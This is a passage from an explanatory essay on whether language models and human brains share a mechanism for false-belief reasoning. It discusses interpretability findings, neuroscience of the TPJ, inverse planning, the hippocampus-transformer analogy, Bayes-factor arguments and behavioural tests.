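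A companion paper by the same team, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), reports a shared selector for beliefs, counterfactuals, other times and the contents of pictures. If so, a model may use much the same mechanism for Tom's belief about the jar and for an old photograph of it. That would fit the finding that disabling "belief" units impairs entity tracking. Such a mechanism would differ from the rTPJ, which responds much more strongly to beliefs than to photographs.

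### How far the account reaches

Prakash and colleagues studied Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the only three of 15 models that answered more than 80% of questions correctly both with and without the visibility sentences. Their scores ranged from 88% to 97%. The experiments on activations used only stories for which the model had answered correctly. All three models showed the same mechanism, but models that do worse on the task could use a different one.

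The stories came from four templates, and the prompt explained the rules, including that a character forms beliefs only by acting or observing. Patients who hear the story about Tom get no such explanation. A more basic difference is that each container is filled only once, so a character either knows what is in it or has no idea, and never holds an outdated belief. The main experiments therefore describe how a model keeps track of who knows what, which is only part of a false-belief task.

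The researchers also tried BigToM, a set of more natural stories in which characters actually hold false beliefs. In one, a barista fills a jug with oat milk and a colleague secretly replaces it with almond milk. Llama-3-70B-Instruct seemed to use similar lookbacks at similar layers, but the tags were encoded along different directions from those in the simple stories. Prakash and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. In stories with three characters, all three models could still answer when no character saw another, but none was reliable when the answer depended on who could see whom.

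Order tags also work less well in longer lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, gave nine models up to 20 facts such as "Ann loves pie" and then asked about one of them. The models retrieved facts at the beginning and end of the list mainly by position, but position explained only about 20% of their behaviour in the middle. There they relied more on the words themselves, or on a direct pointer to the answer. Combining the three methods predicted the models' output probabilities with 95% agreement. None of these facts involved beliefs, but models would presumably have the same problem with a story that has many characters.

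*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that newer models also go back to the story when they reach the question. The study used nested questions, such as where Amy thinks Ben thinks an object is. When Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B answered correctly, blocking attention from the question and answer to the one paragraph that determined the correct answer lowered that answer's log-probability by 16.7 and 12.1 respectively, making it about 18 million and 180,000 times less likely. Blocking random paragraphs had almost no effect. Many wrong answers were right for a simpler question, such as where Amy herself thinks the object is, and most of those depended on the paragraph that answered the simpler question. So these models retrieve evidence from the story, but often the wrong evidence. The experiment doesn't show whether they use order tags to find it.

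### What is known about the brain's computation

Researchers know a good deal about where the brain responds to beliefs and something about when. In three studies that Saxe describes in her chapter on the right TPJ, the region's response peaked when a longer story mentioned a character's thoughts, before any question was asked. The blood signal that fMRI measures is too slow to show what the neurons did from one word to the next.

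Koster-Hale and Saxe (2013), in *Theory of Mind*, acknowledge that much less is known about the computations in the brain's theory-of-mind regions than about where those regions are. More than a decade later, Kim, Theriault and Young (2024) still find it unclear how best to characterize the processes behind the network's activity. *Pseudo‐mechanistic Explanations in Psychology and Cognitive Neuroscience* objects that researchers identify what each region contributes by correlating its activity with tasks. Such a correlation shows that a region is involved but doesn't explain the steps of the computation, just as a list of selective units doesn't explain them in a model.

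One candidate account treats theory of mind as an inverse problem. People's beliefs and desires cause their actions, and an observer has to reason backwards from the actions. Inverse planning does this with Bayes' rule:

*P*(belief, desire | action) ∝ *P*(action | belief, desire) × *P*(belief, desire)

Suppose Tom wants a jar that you moved to the cupboard, and you think there is an even chance that he saw you through the window as you moved it. If he saw you, he will go to the cupboard with probability 0.9, and if he didn't, with probability 0.1. If he then goes to the cupboard, the probability that he saw you rises to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9.

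This is a precise account of what an observer should conclude, but it doesn't explain how neurons might calculate it. It also deals with inferring beliefs from actions, whereas in the lookback stories the model infers Bob's belief from what he saw. A direct comparison would require stories in which both a person and a model have to infer a belief from an action.

The other main candidate, predictive coding, does describe parts that could be neurons. In Koster-Hale and Saxe's version, predictor neurons carry expectations down to lower levels of processing. Error neurons compare these with the incoming information and send up whatever the prediction failed to explain. If Tom thinks the jar is on the table, an observer's error neurons should respond weakly when he walks to the table and strongly when he walks straight to the cupboard.

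Richardson and Saxe (2019) cite several studies in which theory-of-mind regions responded more to actions that were unexpected given what the person thought or wanted. But surprising events also attract attention and take longer to process, which could produce the same result. In *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain*, irrational actions increased activity in general attention regions, and the evidence for a specifically social error signal was less conclusive. *An evaluation of neurocognitive models of theory of mind* tested a related idea, that the right TPJ generates and checks predictions about external events. As predicted, the region was active in false-belief tasks, strategic games and social animations, but it was also active when people judged mental states from photographs of eyes, which the theory did not predict.

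Saxe cites patients with damage to the left TPJ who failed both belief and photograph tasks, but not other tasks that require resisting a tempting answer. She suggests that the left TPJ helps people think about representations in general. If the model's selector handles pictures as well as beliefs, the left TPJ may be a closer counterpart to it than the rTPJ, although the two are alike only in what they handle.

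*Impaired spontaneous belief inference following acquired damage* (Biervoye, Dricot and colleagues, 2016) describes two patients with damage almost entirely in the left posterior TPJ. They could take another person's belief into account only when told to say what that person thought or would do. In these patients, at least, starting to consider a belief seems to be separable from working out what it is. The lookback experiments don't test whether a model would start to consider a belief unprompted, because every prompt asks about a belief outright.

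The neuroscience literature has no equivalent of the table for Bob and the beer. Nobody has traced the information that Tom left the room from one group of neurons to the next, or altered it along the way and watched the answer change.

### A bridge through the hippocampus

The closest thing to a formal link between a model's attention and the brain comes from research on memory. *Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation* (Whittington, Warren and Behrens, 2021) compares the transformer with the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine, a mathematical model of the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex.

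The machine moves around a grid and learns to predict what it will find. If it sees a cat, then goes north to a dog, east to a frog, south to a pig and west again, it should expect the cat. It stores each experience by multiplying every element of a location code *g* with every element of an observation *x*, which gives a memory vector *p*. It then adds the memories together in a matrix *M* = Σ *p*ᵀ*p*. Presenting a query *q* to this matrix gives

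*qM* = Σ (*q*·*p*)*p*

so each memory comes back in proportion to its similarity to the query. Attention weights work in the same way, except that they also go through the exponential and the division shown earlier, an operation called softmax. When the query is a location alone, the comparison simplifies to

memory model: *x*_retrieved = (*αgG*ᵀ)*X*

transformer: *x*_retrieved = softmax(*gG*ᵀ/√*d*)*X*

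where *G* lists the past locations, *X* lists what was there and *α* is a constant.

The correspondence holds for a single retrieval step without the usual non-linearity, assuming that two extra weighting terms are roughly constant. Whittington and colleagues also modify the transformer so that only position codes determine where attention goes, and each position code is calculated from the previous one and the latest movement. After training, these position codes resembled grid cells, entorhinal neurons that fire at regularly spaced locations. Llama and the other models in the belief experiments don't have these modifications.

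A location code retrieves what was at that location, much as "first character, first object" retrieves a drink in a lookback. But this method can retrieve any bound pair of things, and the paper tests it on spatial tasks and discusses other relational structures, such as family trees. The paper does not model beliefs, and none of the hippocampal recordings from patients were made during a false-belief task. Whittington and colleagues point out that people with major hippocampal damage can still talk and understand speech, and hypothesize that parts of the cortex might perform a similar computation for language. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026), which develops the comparison for current models, also describes it as functional, not anatomical.

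### Differences in design

A model keeps a vector for every earlier token in its context, so when it reaches the question it can go back to the exact word "beer". The patients in the dmPFC recordings heard each story once and had to remember it. In a study by You and colleagues, 20 people answered questions about three stories that they couldn't reread while answering. They got 58% of the simplest belief questions right and 7% of those with four nested beliefs. GPT-6 Sol, answering without extended reasoning, scored 92% and 33% on the same two kinds of question across the full set of stories. It isn't possible to say how much of this gap is due to reasoning about beliefs and how much to memory.

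Memory matters in simpler tasks. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) used short narratives in which up to four objects move between up to four places, and the models tracked the objects better than people did. But Gur-Arieh and colleagues' results for the middle of a list show that exact storage doesn't guarantee exact retrieval. People also remember the beginning and end of a list best, though the cause may be different.

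Brain regions send signals in both directions, and activity can circulate for as long as a person keeps thinking. In a transformer, information passes through a fixed number of layers, and later layers can't send signals back to earlier ones while the model processes the same token. Predictive coding of the kind Koster-Hale and Saxe describe depends on such feedback, so a transformer can't carry it out in that form in a single pass. When a model writes out its reasoning, each word becomes new input, which creates a loop. The lookback experiments measured an immediate answer, so they don't show whether written reasoning uses the same steps.

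Finally, the models in the lookback experiments learned from text, without the social life that children have had by the time they pass false-belief tasks. The models could still have arrived at the same method as people, and they evidently learned a good deal from text about who can know what. But according to Steele and colleagues' summary, *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* found that patterns in language did not fully account for people's sensitivity to what a character knows. People may therefore use something that these models had not learned from text.

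## What similarity of function shows about shared mechanism

Researchers seldom spell out the argument for a shared mechanism. Written as premises and a conclusion, it goes like this:

1. The human brain contains neurons that fire differently for false and true beliefs.
2. Language models contain units whose values differ for false and true beliefs.
3. So brains and models work out what Tom believes by the same mechanism.

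The second premise is doubtful, given the controls missing from the 2023 unit study. But even if both premises are true, the conclusion follows only if two systems with elements selective for the same thing must share a mechanism, and few researchers would defend that claim.

In *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest and Martin (2023) find that much of the work comparing neural networks with brains assumes that if a model correlates with human behaviour or brain data, it does what people do. They think this rule is backwards. A model that does what people do should correlate with their data, but so might many models that don't. Inferring the mechanism from the correlation is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, like concluding from a wet street that it has rained.

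They also notice that researchers apply the rule in only one direction. Pixel changes that no person would see can make an image classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon. Researchers rarely conclude from this that the classifier is unlike human vision. They usually change its training or look for something human in the mistake. Researchers studying beliefs could easily do the same, counting matches as evidence for a shared mechanism and blaming mismatches on the stories or the size of the model.

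Guest and Martin's main example is a pair of clocks that look identical and show the same time, but one has clockwork inside and the other has a chip. Opening one teaches you nothing about the inside of the other. Very different mechanisms can do the same job, which philosophers call multiple realizability. Similar function therefore doesn't establish a shared mechanism, but a difference in material doesn't rule out a shared procedure either. Long division, for example, is the same procedure on paper and in a computer program.

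### Three claims in one

"The model does what the brain does" can mean several things. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for studying an information-processing system, and *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) applies them to language models. The computational level covers which problem the system solves and why. The algorithmic level covers how the system represents the problem and what steps it takes to solve it. The implementational level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps.

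Brains and computer chips obviously differ at the implementational level. The other two levels give three separate claims about a person and a model hearing the story of the jar:

- **Same input and output:** both answer "the table".
- **Same information:** both have an internal record that Tom thinks the jar is on the table, separate from the record that it is in the cupboard.
- **Same algorithm:** both create and use those records by the same steps.

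The second claim can be true when the third is false. One system might work out Tom's belief as soon as he leaves the room and keep it up to date. Another might store the events and work out the belief only when somebody asks. By the time they answer, both contain the same information.

| Evidence | Same input and output | Same information | Same algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Direct evidence | Weak evidence | Very weak evidence |
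| Selective neurons or units, and decoding | None | Good evidence if controls rule out other differences | Very weak evidence |
| Predicting brain activity from a model | None | Some evidence, after controls for position and word rate | Very weak evidence |
| Disabling or altering units | None | Shows whether the model uses the information | Evidence about the model's steps only |
| Tracing the steps in both systems | None needed | Good evidence | Direct evidence |

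Hu and colleagues distinguish a further claim, that the shared algorithm is literally a theory of other minds, which the observer uses to infer mental states from actions, as in inverse planning. Psychologists disagree about whether people do this. People may instead imagine themselves in the other person's place and consult their own decision-making, or link what they see directly to a mental state. Anyone who claims a model shares the human algorithm should therefore specify which algorithm they mean.

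### What the discovery of selective units is worth

An argument can be invalid as logic and still provide evidence. Bayes' rule shows how much:

odds after the test = odds before × *P*(result | same algorithm) / *P*(result | different algorithm)

The fraction is called the Bayes factor. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose you start 20% confident that a model shares the brain's algorithm, which is odds of 0.25.

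Finding units that distinguish false-belief from true-belief stories is weak evidence that a model uses the brain's algorithm. A model with that algorithm would almost certainly have such units (a probability of 0.99, say), but a model with a different algorithm would probably have them too. To answer "Where is the jar?" correctly, a system must output "the cupboard" after one story and "the table" after the other, so something inside it must differ between the two. In principle, no single unit has to show that difference consistently across stories, but with hundreds of thousands of units it would be surprising if none did, so 0.95 seems fair. The Bayes factor is 0.99/0.95 = 1.04, which raises confidence that the model uses the brain's algorithm from 20% to 20.7%.

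If anything, 0.95 may be too low. In the 2023 study, classifiers could often tell the stories apart using the activations of small models that couldn't answer the belief questions.

A stronger test would be to find out which mistakes people make under particular conditions, predict that the model will make the same ones, and then check. A model with the brain's algorithm might still fail because it differs from a person in other ways, so say it passes with probability 0.6. A model with a different algorithm would pass only by luck, say with probability 0.05.

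| | Selective units | Predicted mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of passing with the same algorithm | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| Probability of passing with a different algorithm | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Bayes factor for a pass | 1.04 | 12 |
| Confidence after a pass (from 20%) | 20.7% | 75% |
| Confidence after a fail (from 20%) | 4.8% | 9.5% |

The weak test has some use, because if the 2023 study had found no selective units, your confidence in a shared algorithm should have dropped to about 5%. The study did find them, which removed a possible objection but added almost no support.

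The table also shows what is wrong with the one-sided habit Guest and Martin describe. If you start with 20% confidence, you would expect the model to pass the strong test 16% of the time (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05). A pass would raise your confidence to 75% and a failure would lower it to 9.5%. Weighted by how likely each result is, these average out to the confidence you started with (0.16 × 75% + 0.84 × 9.5% ≈ 20%). You therefore can't claim the full increase from a pass if you would have explained away a failure.

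Several weak results combine into stronger evidence only if they are independent. The selective units, the decoding accuracy and the pattern across layers in the 2023 study all came from the same 76 stories. If the units respond to story details such as fallen wallets rather than to beliefs, that could explain all three results.

### Reverse inference

Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, did this kind of calculation with real counts. He was criticizing reverse inference, in which researchers infer a particular mental process from activity in a brain region. His example was Broca's area, a frontal region known for its role in language. In a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons, the area was active in 166 of the 869 that involved language (19%) and 199 of the 2,353 that didn't (8.5%). The Bayes factor is 0.191/0.085 ≈ 2.3. By a common convention,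 a factor below 3 is weak evidence, 3 to 10 is moderate and above 10 is strong. If you thought there was an even chance that a task involved language, seeing the area active should raise your confidence only to 69%.

The calculation depends on how selective the region is. Smaller regions gave higher factors, with 4.5 for a cube 4 millimetres wide and 1.7 for one 40 millimetres wide. *Inferring Mental States from Brain Data* points out that some regions take part in so many activities that seeing them active reveals very little about which one is going on.

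Comparing brains with models usually involves two reverse inferences, since belief reasoning is inferred both from active neurons in the brain and from active units in the model. The second inference is doubtful because disabling "belief" units has impaired models' tracking of ordinary objects about as much as their answers about beliefs.

*Brain Imaging, Forward Inference, and Theories of Reasoning* describes an alternative, in which researchers take two tasks that one theory treats as the same process and another treats as different, then check whether brain activity differs between them. This is easy to adapt to models, using reasoning about beliefs and reasoning about outdated photographs as the two tasks. The rTPJ responds differently to the two, while the models that Steele and colleagues studied appear to use one selector for both, which is some evidence against the brain and the models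 sharing an organization. However, the method assumes that a single process occurs in the same place in both tasks, and a finding of no difference may only mean that the measurement was too coarse.

### A chip with a "Donkey Kong transistor"

An element that responds selectively may still play no part in the calculation it seems to reflect. Jonas and Kording (2017) showed this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, using a system that engineers understand completely. They applied the standard methods of neuroscience to an exact simulation of the MOS 6502, a 3,510-transistor chip from early home computers and game consoles, while it ran three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall).

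Jonas and Kording found that some transistors in a chip running a video game were strongly "tuned" to the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, much as a neuron in a visual area might be. They knew from the chip's design that none of the tuned transistors they examined dealt directly with brightness. They suspect the tuning came from differences between stages of the game.

They then disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still started. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the remaining 385 stopped only one game, such as Donkey Kong. These transistors do simple jobs that the game happened to need, such as helping to add two numbers, so it would be a mistake to call them Donkey Kong transistors. The belief units that turned out to matter for entity tracking may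 be a similar case.

The methods Jonas and Kording tested don't include the most informative ones now used on language models. They never copied a value from one run into another to see whether the output changed in a predicted way, as Prakash and colleagues did with the beer and the coffee. An intervention is much less likely to produce a predicted answer by accident than to break a game. This is a better objection to their study than the difference between brains and chips. Jonas and Kording agree that one should be careful about generalizing, but see little reason to expect the same methods to work better on brains, which are far more complicated.

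This objection is now weaker for models, because researchers can show that certain models use the belief information that a classifier decodes. It still applies to the dmPFC neurons, because nobody has done a comparable experiment on them.

### Why the parallels might still matter

The best argument for inferring a shared mechanism from similar function is that the task limits the possible solutions. Any system that can report both where the jar is and where Tom thinks it is has to keep the two locations apart, and to update the believed location only when Tom could have learned of the change. Two systems that do this well are therefore likely to have something in common, even if one developed through evolution and childhood and the other through training on text.

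The platonic representation hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, is a general version of this idea. It holds that as AI models improve, their internal representations converge, because they all learn about the same world. Its main evidence is that as vision and language models get larger, they increasingly represent the same pairs of things as similar. If the trend extends to brains, a good enough model would represent the world much as people do.

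Models' answers to false-belief questions also show a hint of convergence. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* compared the answers of 41 models and found that the more accurate models tended to answer alike. But models from the same developer also gave similar answers, so design and training still clearly mattered.

Convergence of this kind is mostly evidence of shared information. Two people can agree on the distances between cities and still plan a trip in different ways. The models also have similar architectures and were trained on much of the same text, so their similarity to each other is weak evidence that they would resemble a brain. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that even a single model retrieved simple facts in three ways, depending partly on where the fact was in a list, so systems that perform the same task need not use the same method.

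The other positive argument holds even if language models and brains share no algorithm. Biologists learn a lot from flies and mice because they can do experiments on them that they can't do on people, and language models allow even more experiments. Jonas and Kording recommend testing the methods of neuroscience on such systems first. Work on language models has already shown a reason for caution, because the units a localizer picks out are often not the ones that matter most for the task.

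Results from models can also suggest what to look for in people. An earlier study found that GPT-3 was more likely to name an object's old location after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the". *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* tested people for the same effect and found it.

Guest and Martin don't object to using models this way, but they ask researchers to name a shared property that is specific enough to be interesting. The claim that the model and the brain both transform their input nonlinearly is true but trivial. The claim that both store a tag beside each fact and retrieve the fact by matching the tag is much better, because it could turn out to be false of the brain.

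### Do models answer as people do?

The comparison would be less interesting if models didn't answer false-belief questions the way people do, and whether they did was the main point of dispute in 2023. Tomer Ullman took a story in which Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and made the bag transparent. GPT-3.5 still predicted that Sam would think it contained chocolate. Hu and colleagues note that people also do worse on such altered stories, though not as badly as the models of that time. Keller and Eisenmann describe later work in which stating outright what a transparent bag implies removed many of the errors, so those models may have had trouble with transparent bags rather than with beliefs.

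Newer models do much better. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reports that models trained to reason before answering are more robust to such changes. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested GPT-5 for the curse of knowledge, people's tendency to let what they know affect their judgement of what someone else will do. GPT-5 showed no sign of this bias, giving a probability of about 100% that a mistaken character would look in the old location and 0% that the character would look in the real one.

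*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tested whether models and people could bring about beliefs in others by planning and acting, not just answer questions about those beliefs. On the false-belief tasks, GPT-5 succeeded about 80% of the time, people 55% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 34%. Testing actions is useful because, as *Agentic Large Language Models* notes, models that can state what someone believes don't always behave accordingly.

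High scores also have problems as evidence. Reasoning models' output sometimes identifies a story as a classic false-belief test, so the models may be applying a known solution. Hu and colleagues also warn of "training away", in which a developer trains a model on the examples it failed. In their multiplication example, this would mean adding each missed product to the lookup table, which raises the score without changing the method. They recommend testing models whose weights are public and fixed.

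*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* tested 41 language models and 613 people on 192 short passages. The passages came from 12 scenarios in which one character moves an object while a second is either present or away. Each person completed one passage, and for each model the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to the two locations. People were right 82.7% of the time, the best model 74.5% and the average model 56.4%. Only 14 of the 41 models reliably changed their answers according to what the second character knew. In a separate run, all seven larger models did so, but none scored above 73.4%. The study left out the leading closed models and did not let the models reason in writing, so it doesn't contradict the GPT-5 results.

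Models do worse or better than people depending on the model and the test. Neither result shows whether models and people use the same algorithm. A careful pupil and a tired one can use the same method of long multiplication and get very different marks. A teacher would learn more about their methods from the kinds of mistakes they make.

The word "thinks" misleads both models and people, and the size of its effect in people was almost exactly in the middle of the models' range. The researchers' simple explanation is that writers often use "X thinks" when X may be wrong, so a person or model exposed to enough language could learn the association. The effect of what the character actually knew was larger in people than in any of the 41 models. Across the passages, the best model's preferences explained 26% of the variation in people's answers. The models therefore most resembled people on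 the effect that may have the least to do with tracking beliefs.

### The same strategy in one game but not in another

In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) fitted models of strategy to the choices of 251 people and 2,099 runs of language models. In the first game, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. A simple player learns which choice has been rewarded. A more sophisticated one tracks how often the employer inspects. The most sophisticated also considers how its own choices will change what the employer expects, a strategy called influence play.

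GPT-5 earned about as much as people did, and the influence play model fitted both best. They may not share a strategy, though, because when the researchers used the fitted model to simulate new games, it reproduced how often people switched between working and shirking but not how often GPT-5 did. The simulated GPT-5 switched 43% of the time and the real one 53%.

The second game was rock-paper-scissors against computer opponents of three levels of sophistication. GPT-5 did better than people overall, and its results improved as its opponents became more sophisticated, while people's got slightly worse. People seemed to revise their estimate of the opponent's level as they played, whereas a simpler model of strategy was enough to explain GPT-5's choices. This difference is not clear-cut, because the more complex model fitted GPT-5's choices equally well and ranked lower only because of its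 complexity.

When Sohail and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to predict the employer's move before choosing, the strategy that best fit its choices changed from simple reward learning to influence play. A strategy inferred from choices therefore depends partly on the prompt. The models also had a written list of the last ten rounds, which the people didn't. The researchers acknowledge that they can't give a mechanistic explanation, because all the models they tested were closed.

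*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's answers fit one consistent account of how mental states cause behaviour, even if that account isn't the human one. GPT-4o is an old model, but the idea is useful because a system whose predictions about a person contradict each other from one situation to the next is unlikely to be using a single general procedure, even if it gets many individual questions right.

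### Tests from weakest to strongest

The tests below are in rough order of how much a pass should raise confidence in a shared algorithm.

1. **Selectivity.** Some neurons and some units distinguish false-belief from true-belief stories. Almost any capable system would pass.

2. **Decoding that carries over.** A classifier trained on one kind of story works on another, in both brain and model. This makes it less likely that either system is responding to something incidental in the stories. It is still evidence about information, not steps.

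3. **Matched errors.** People and models find the same stories hard and give the same wrong answers. The comparison has to be fair, so either people can reread the story or the model has to work under a similar limit on memory. Researchers also need to rule out habits of language as the cause, as the example of "thinks" shows.

4. **Matched controls.** The neurons and the units respond alike across a whole set of comparisons: outdated photographs, misleading signs, a character who secretly watches the change, and one's own false beliefs. Each control gives the two systems another chance to differ. Predicting the results for the model from the brain data beforehand would make a match far more convincing than finding one afterwards.

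5. **Matched effects of intervention.** Disturbing the same step in both systems produces the same specific mistake. In the lookback experiments, giving "beer" and "coffee" each other's tags made the model name the wrong drink. If people use such tags, disturbing the corresponding neurons should make them confuse Bob's drink with Carla's, not simply answer at random or fall back on what is really in the bottle. Surgeons can't yet do this, because electrical stimulation isn't precise enough and nobody knows which neurons would hold the tags.
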